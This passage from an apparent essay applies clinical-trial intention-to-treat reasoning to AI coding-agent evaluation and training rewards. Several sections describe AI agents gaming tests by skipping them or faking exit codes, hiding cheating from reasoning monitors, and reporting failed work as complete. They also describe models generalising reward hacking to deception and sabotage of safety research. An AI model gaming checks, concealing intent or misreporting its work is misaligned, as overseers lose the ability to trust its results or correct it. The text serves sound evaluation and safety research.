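| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, while the rate of clean passes rose by 20.3 points. A developer looking only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without it, total passes could stay high late in training even as clean passes fell sharply, because the agent increasingly relied on shortcuts.

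The same monitor decided which runs to penalise and which passes to call clean. Any shortcut it couldn't recognise would count as a clean pass, so the 0.56% is probably too low. A separate check, such as rerunning the original tests or asking people to review a random sample, would give a better estimate.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) adjusts the advantage to discourage hacking, and its results also suggest that preventing hacks helps models learn more. Its most effective version reduced the hack rate of two small Qwen3 models from 79% to 18% and from 75% to 16%. Their scores on LeetCode programming problems rose from 11.5 to 20.1 and from 14.0 to 24.5.

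### Penalties can teach concealment

Penalising a model when its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this in March 2025, in experiments that included hacks that ended the test process early or made the test runner skip tests. Rogero cites the result as a reason not to include monitoring of the model's reasoning in the reward.

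Penalising a model's reasoning rewards innocent-looking text, which the model can produce without changing what it does. Developers can still read the reasoning to find new hacks, then penalise the actions. This leaves some pressure to conceal hacks, since a model could learn actions that the monitor doesn't recognise.

More recent experiments show that whether a model conceals its cheating can depend on the prompt. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, small models kept cheating during training under every prompt tested, mainly by manipulating the exit code of the test process. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged the method in its reasoning in at least 97% of confirmed hacks under three of the five prompts, but in less than 2% under the other two. Those two prompts delayed hacking and reduced it modestly, but a developer who relied on the model's reasoning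 to detect it would have missed nearly all the remaining hacks.

### Can the habit spread beyond tests?

Rewarding a skipped test could also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack its rewards in training became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

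They had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A hack then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to generalise from it to deception or disobedience. Why this works is still poorly understood. Dubiński and colleagues later reported, in April 2026, that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

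*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation on models that solve small arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by changing the test file. The researchers inoculated the models by adding a sentence to the training prompt that pointed towards the loophole. Two small Qwen models then cheated almost 100% of the time, but they almost stopped when the researchers removed the sentence. The models had learned to cheat when the prompt contained that sentence, so a similar sentence in a real task might make them cheat again.

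Inoculation also doesn't repair the reward. If the model cheats in almost every training run, it gets little practice at solving the problem. Developers need to fix the denominator and the tests first, and can use inoculation to limit the damage from the loopholes they miss.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this remains a problem for larger models. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, that led versions of OpenAI's o3 to believe that people wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the grader rewarded, which is a reason not to trust an agent to leave an inconvenient test in place.

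### Rewarding an honest report of failure

An agent that can't pass a test should be able to say so. Under the usual reward, reporting that a test is impossible earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while an undetected cheat earns 1. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving OpenAI's models a way to stop and ask for help greatly reduced their cheating. Rewarding agents for using this option might reduce cheating further, but rewarding every report that a test is impossible would encourage them to give up.

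Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and reporting that the task can't be solved earns 0.3. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task would average 0.2 by trying, so it does better by reporting. In the earlier example, it would give up on all 50 hard tasks and lose about 10 real solutions.

Developers can reduce this problem by paying only for reports that are true. They could mix deliberately impossible tasks into training and reward a report only on those. Suppose a correct report earns 0.5, and the agent has a 20% chance of solving a task if the task is possible:

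| Agent's estimate that the task is impossible | Average reward for reporting | Average reward for trying honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The agent now does better by trying the first task and reporting the second. Reporting also has to earn more than cheating. If a monitor catches 60% of cheats and those earn zero, cheating on an impossible task earns 0.4 on average, so a correct report would have to earn more than 0.4 when the agent is sure the task is impossible. Better detection or a larger penalty for caught cheats would allow a smaller reward for reporting.

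The agent could exploit this scheme as well. It might damage the test environment and then truthfully report that the test can't pass, so the grader has to check the claim in its own clean copy of the environment. The agent might also learn to recognise the artificial tasks by superficial signs instead of learning to spot real contradictions.

Jackson and colleagues based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The developers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

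Agents also often stop before reaching their limits. Zeng and colleagues classified 2,157 final reports from their benchmark. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 admitted gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models. The two Claude models' reports were more useful, but rewarding every admitted gap would also have rewarded them for stopping early.

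A separate bonus for accuracy avoids much of this conflict. Suppose an agent receives 0.1 for a correct account of which planned tests passed, failed or didn't run, whatever the result:

| Result | Accurate report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Every planned test passes | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| A test fails or doesn't run | 0.1 | 0 |

An accurate report always adds 0.1 to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by giving up on a task it might solve. An agent that skips a test still gets none of the reward for passing, even if it admits to skipping it. The grader should require specific test names and results, because otherwise an agent could earn the bonus with a statement too vague to be wrong.

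## Where does the comparison with clinical trials break down?

### A single pass rate has no comparison group

Intention-to-treat analysis preserves the similarity that random assignment creates between the two groups being compared. An evaluator who runs one agent on 500 tasks and reports its pass rate has only one group, so counting every run needs a different justification.

Medicine has a close equivalent in the single-arm trial, where every patient receives the new treatment. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) still tells researchers, in general, to analyse everyone who started treatment, and warns against choosing patients by their outcomes. Leaving out some patients who didn't recover overstates the share of treated patients who recover. Similarly, if the question is how many of 500 planned tasks an agent can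 complete, the denominator is 500. Another reason to keep all 500 is that developers, evaluators and agents can all gain by removing failures.

As an exception, the agency allows trials to exclude people who turn out never to have had the disease. They would be free of it at the end whatever the treatment did, so counting them exaggerates the benefit. A coding task whose tests already pass on the original code causes the same problem, because an agent that does nothing passes it. Removing such a task usually lowers the score, so evaluators have little incentive to abuse this exception.

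Evaluators usually compare agents on identical tasks, which removes differences in difficulty completely, whereas random assignment only evens them out on average. But this advantage disappears if the agents' results cover different tasks. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that one of four agents in a set of web-browsing results had no runs in one of the four groups of tasks. After Huang dropped that group and weighted the other three equally, every agent's score fell, by up to 5.1 points, but their order stayed the same.

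Comparing runs on identical tasks also doesn't help if the evaluator selects runs by something that happened during them. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example that works like a per-protocol analysis. Suppose an optional tool is useless, so an agent passes half its runs with or without it, but the agent opens the tool only in runs that are going to pass. An evaluator who compares just those runs with tool-free runs on the same tasks finds a pass rate of 100% with the tool and 50% without it. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all the runs in which the tool was available with all those in which it wasn't, correctly gives 50% for both, even though nobody assigned anything at random.

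Some agent studies use random assignment, and the trial method applies to them almost unchanged. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises interventions during a run, such as reviewing an action the agent has proposed. Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests in which updates to Composer reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages from users by 3.13%. Other researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains how intention-to-treat analysis applies to such a study when some people never adopt the tool.

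### An agent may keep its own records

A patient can exaggerate a symptom or throw away pills, but can't delete a row from the trial's database. A coding agent can often edit the tests, run them and report the total. This makes it less like a patient and more like a trial's sponsor or investigators, such as those who removed dead patients from the analysis of the Anturane trial.

The comparison with trials is still useful, but the relevant methods are the ones that keep interested parties away from the records. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), for example, the pre-registered analysis on one benchmark can start only after a sealed replay of how each run ended, and the program that collects the data can't write the file that completes the replay. The precaution has limits. In another of the paper's experiments, data collection stopped early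 and the planned analysis could not run, so the researchers chose a different outcome measure afterwards and disclosed the change.

Sponsors also have more to lose than agents. A sponsor that falsifies a trial risks prosecution and damage to its reputation, whereas an agent faces only whatever penalty its developers built into training. An agent's assurance that it excluded nothing is therefore weaker evidence than a sponsor's. But an evaluator can log every command an agent runs and rerun the tests on its code, while a regulator can't replay what a sponsor's staff did. Evaluators should therefore rely on access controls and outside records.

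### Training can turn a rule into a target

A clinical trial applies its exclusion rule once, and patients don't get better at meeting it. Training applies a rule to thousands of runs and makes whatever behavior earned a higher reward more common. Composer, for example, learned to make invalid tool calls because its developers discarded the runs that contained them.

Training can quickly make a rare, accidental exclusion common. Suppose an agent triggers an exclusion in 1 of every 1,000 runs that it would otherwise fail, and each round of training raises the odds of this by 10%. After 73 rounds, it would trigger one in half of those runs. The 10% is invented, but Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and at that pace 73 rounds would take about 15 days.

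Drug companies can also adapt, by learning from one trial what regulators will accept and designing the next one accordingly. But each lesson takes years, and regulators can revise their guidance in the meantime. The only difference is that coding agents adapt faster during training, so a loophole too rare to affect a trial could come to dominate a training run.

Keeping the exclusion rule secret would offer little protection during training, because a model can learn to exploit it from the rewards alone. A better defence is never to give an excluded case a higher reward than a failed one. Investigators can set a trial's exclusion rule beforehand and leave it unchanged, but developers have to keep checking theirs for new loopholes.

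### A broken test has no true result

A coding task can be so faulty that neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the agent, but a count of all tasks still includes it. By contrast, a patient who should never have been enrolled in a clinical trial still either recovers or doesn't.

This is a common problem in one of the main coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks in working copies of the projects. A researcher made the final decisions and classed 200 of the tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and this review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.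 OpenAI describes four main faults:

- The tests insist on details of the code that the instructions never specified, so they reject correct solutions.
- The instructions leave out something that the tests require.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The software company Verdent describes a task whose instructions ask for one leading space while the hidden test requires two. It dates OpenAI's audit to July 2026. In the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had made only that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because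 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Counting broken tasks can put a dishonest agent ahead of a better one. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass:

| | Honest agent | Agent that exploits the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 70 sound tasks | 56 (80%) | 49 (70%) |
| Passes on 30 broken tasks | 0 | 15 (50%) |
| Score over all 100 | 56% | 64% |

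Real scores on SWE-bench Pro show that models pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The first review leaves 531 tasks that aren't known to be broken and the engineers' review leaves 482, so at least 56 or 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests account for some of these, but even if the model passed every task whose main fault was a weak test (about 30 in the first review and 69 in the engineers'), at least 26 or 36 passes were on tasks with other faults. The model may have guessed what those tests required, remembered the published solution or looked it up.

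Clinical trials have invalid cases too, and their rule for ineligible patients offers a partial solution. A fault in a test exists before any agent attempts the task, so evaluators can remove the task for every agent without favouring one, provided they check every task equally carefully for faults. OpenAI's audit did not quite do this, because the 445 tasks that its filter did not flag did not get the full review. The filter relied partly on models' attempts, including records of their failures, so the audit was more likely to miss weak tests than overly strict ones, as was OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the first review did, so more weak tests may remain among the 445.

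This objection to counting every task is largely right, because a score based on flawed tasks is a poor measurement even if it includes all of them. Evaluators should audit the tasks before the first run. If they find a broken task later, they can remove it for all agents and publish the scores with and without it. An agent that finds a broken test while working should report it and let someone else decide whether to exclude it.

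### Lost runs can be repeated

Trialists may never learn what happened to a patient who moves abroad, but evaluators who lose a run to a faulty server can repeat it. Evaluators therefore have less excuse than trialists for publishing incomplete results, and less need to estimate the missing ones.

When runs are easy to repeat, it is also easy to choose the best result. Huang examined four agents on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Counting a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeded raised the agents' scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Readers can't calculate the ordinary pass rate from such a score. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score 94% with four independent attempts, while an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks would still score 50%.

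Evaluators can also favour agents through their choice of which runs to exclude. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, a language model played the user. The evaluators read all 1,910 of its exchanges with the agents and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. They excluded a run only if the mistake could have changed the result on a criterion that the run had failed. This protects agents from unfair failures but keeps any passes that the simulated user's mistakes made possible, so the exclusions can only raise the scores. The evaluators published the number of reruns and exclusions for each version of each agent, so readers can judge how much these could have affected the scores.

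Repeating a run doesn't recreate the same case either, because an agent can behave differently each time. Zhang shows that this can mislead anyone trying to find which tasks a new tool makes worse. Suppose the tool has no effect, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task with or without it. If the evaluator runs each version once, 25% of tasks will pass without the tool and fail with it. With three runs each, the version with the tool will do worse on 34% of tasks, because ties are less common. Repeats give a better estimate of the average effect, but a few per task can't show which tasks were harmed.

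### Counting every case doesn't make the results valid

A full count still accepts hard-coded and looked-up answers as passes. For *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found some extreme examples. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) owed their score to a shortcut. In most of these, the agent had found the paper that the problem came from and copied its solution. Among the runs that the researchers labelled by hand, those that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average and the rest scored 0.403. On another benchmark, WildClawBench, an empty submission received full marks.

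Five of the benchmarks had no such cases, so these rates don't describe agent evaluations in general. The audit's automatic judge also missed 9 of 38 copied solutions that people had found, which suggests the true rate on Frontier Science may be higher. Trials have the same weakness, since intention-to-treat analysis doesn't check whether doctors recorded the right cause of death. In both fields, researchers who count every case still need to check the results separately.

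Counting every case also leaves open how to score a missing result. Scoring it as zero is a composite strategy, not part of intention-to-treat analysis itself. *EgoIntent* (2026), which tests how well models understand videos, scores a missing answer as zero in its main benchmark because giving an answer is part of the task. In its controlled experiments, if a provider's content filter consistently blocks a video, the paper excludes that video for every model being compared. It explains that the two rules answer different questions.

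Scoring a failed run as zero is not cautious when a low score is good. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) measures how often attackers can make an agent do something harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, and counting those runs as resisted attacks would make the model look safer because it failed to function. The paper therefore reports the results with those runs dropped, with them counted as resisted attacks, and with them counted as successful attacks.

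A score that counts outages as failures also changes with how reliable the servers are. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns of the same problem with composite strategies when the rate of intercurrent events differs between an old trial and a new one. An agent that passes 80% of its runs when the servers work scores 72% if outages spoil 10% of all runs and 78.4% if they spoil 2%. Readers who don't know the outage rates could think the agent had improved.

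### Showing that an agent is no worse

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or safer agent is no worse than the one it would replace. Non-inferiority trials do this for medical treatments. Researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and conclude that the new treatment is no worse only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this method to AI systems that make decisions, with a margin of 2 percentage points. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses it to test whether agents understand unfamiliar programs nearly as well as the best human experts.

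In a non-inferiority trial, counting patients who stop or switch treatment can make an inferior drug look adequate. Researchers therefore used to give more weight to per-protocol analysis, which excludes those patients, but *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes growing doubts about it.

The danger that intention-to-treat analysis will be too lenient is smaller in practice than the theory suggests. *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) examined 164 comparisons of antibiotics. Intention-to-treat analysis gave the more pessimistic lower limit for the new drug in 92 of them (56.1%). Patients excluded from the per-protocol analysis had a median success rate of 44%, compared with 89% for those it kept. Success rates near 50% vary more by chance, so including these patients widened the confidence intervals.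 The two analyses reached the same verdict in 143 comparisons. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody can judge whether intention-to-treat analysis is too lenient without first defining the effect the trial should estimate.

Agent comparisons share the problem, though the cause is usually different. An agent rarely switches to the rival system halfway through a run, but crashes, broken tasks and very easy tasks can all hide a difference. Suppose an old agent passes 80% of informative runs and a cheaper one passes 70%, and the developer will accept a loss of up to 8 points:

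| Runs in the count | Old agent | Cheaper agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All informative | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 30% crash and count as failures | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| 30% are on tasks that every agent passes | 86% | 79% | 7 points |

The cheaper agent is too much worse to accept, but with enough runs it could pass the test in the second and third rows. Broken tasks that no agent can pass have the same effect as the crashes. *CoVeR* (2026), which tests when to check a search agent's answers, reports a real case of dilution. One of the three datasets in its combined no-worse test showed almost no variation, and the paper acknowledges that including it narrowed the confidence interval.

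Dropping the crashed runs would restore the 10-point loss in this example, because the crashes affected both agents equally and had nothing to do with the tasks. An evaluator often can't be sure of that, so the safest course is to require both analyses to support the claim. According to Bai and colleagues, European regulators recommend much the same for antibiotic trials, where both count as main analyses.

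Evaluators can also check whether their tasks can reveal a difference between agents by running one known to be weaker, which takes only computing time. A trial can make the same check with a placebo group, but withholding an effective treatment from sick people is often unethical. If the evaluation can't distinguish the weaker agent from the old one, it can't show that the new agent is no worse.

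Too few tasks cause the opposite problem, since a wide confidence interval can't rule out a large loss. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tried to show that a method for making agents follow rules did not reduce their performance by more than 0.10 on average. Its 90 pairs of runs came from six versions of the experiment on the same 15 tasks. Four of the six versions failed the test because their intervals were too wide. Of two versions with the same model set-up, one showed a loss of 0.133 and the other a gain of 0.133. The paper concludes that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

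Small losses can also add up when a developer releases updates often. Jackson and colleagues check each new version of Composer for significant regressions before release, but finding none does not prove that the new version is as good as the last. Twenty updates that each lost 0.2 points would lower the score by 4 points in total, even if no single comparison detected a loss. Testing each version against a fixed older one as well as its predecessor would make the decline easier to see.
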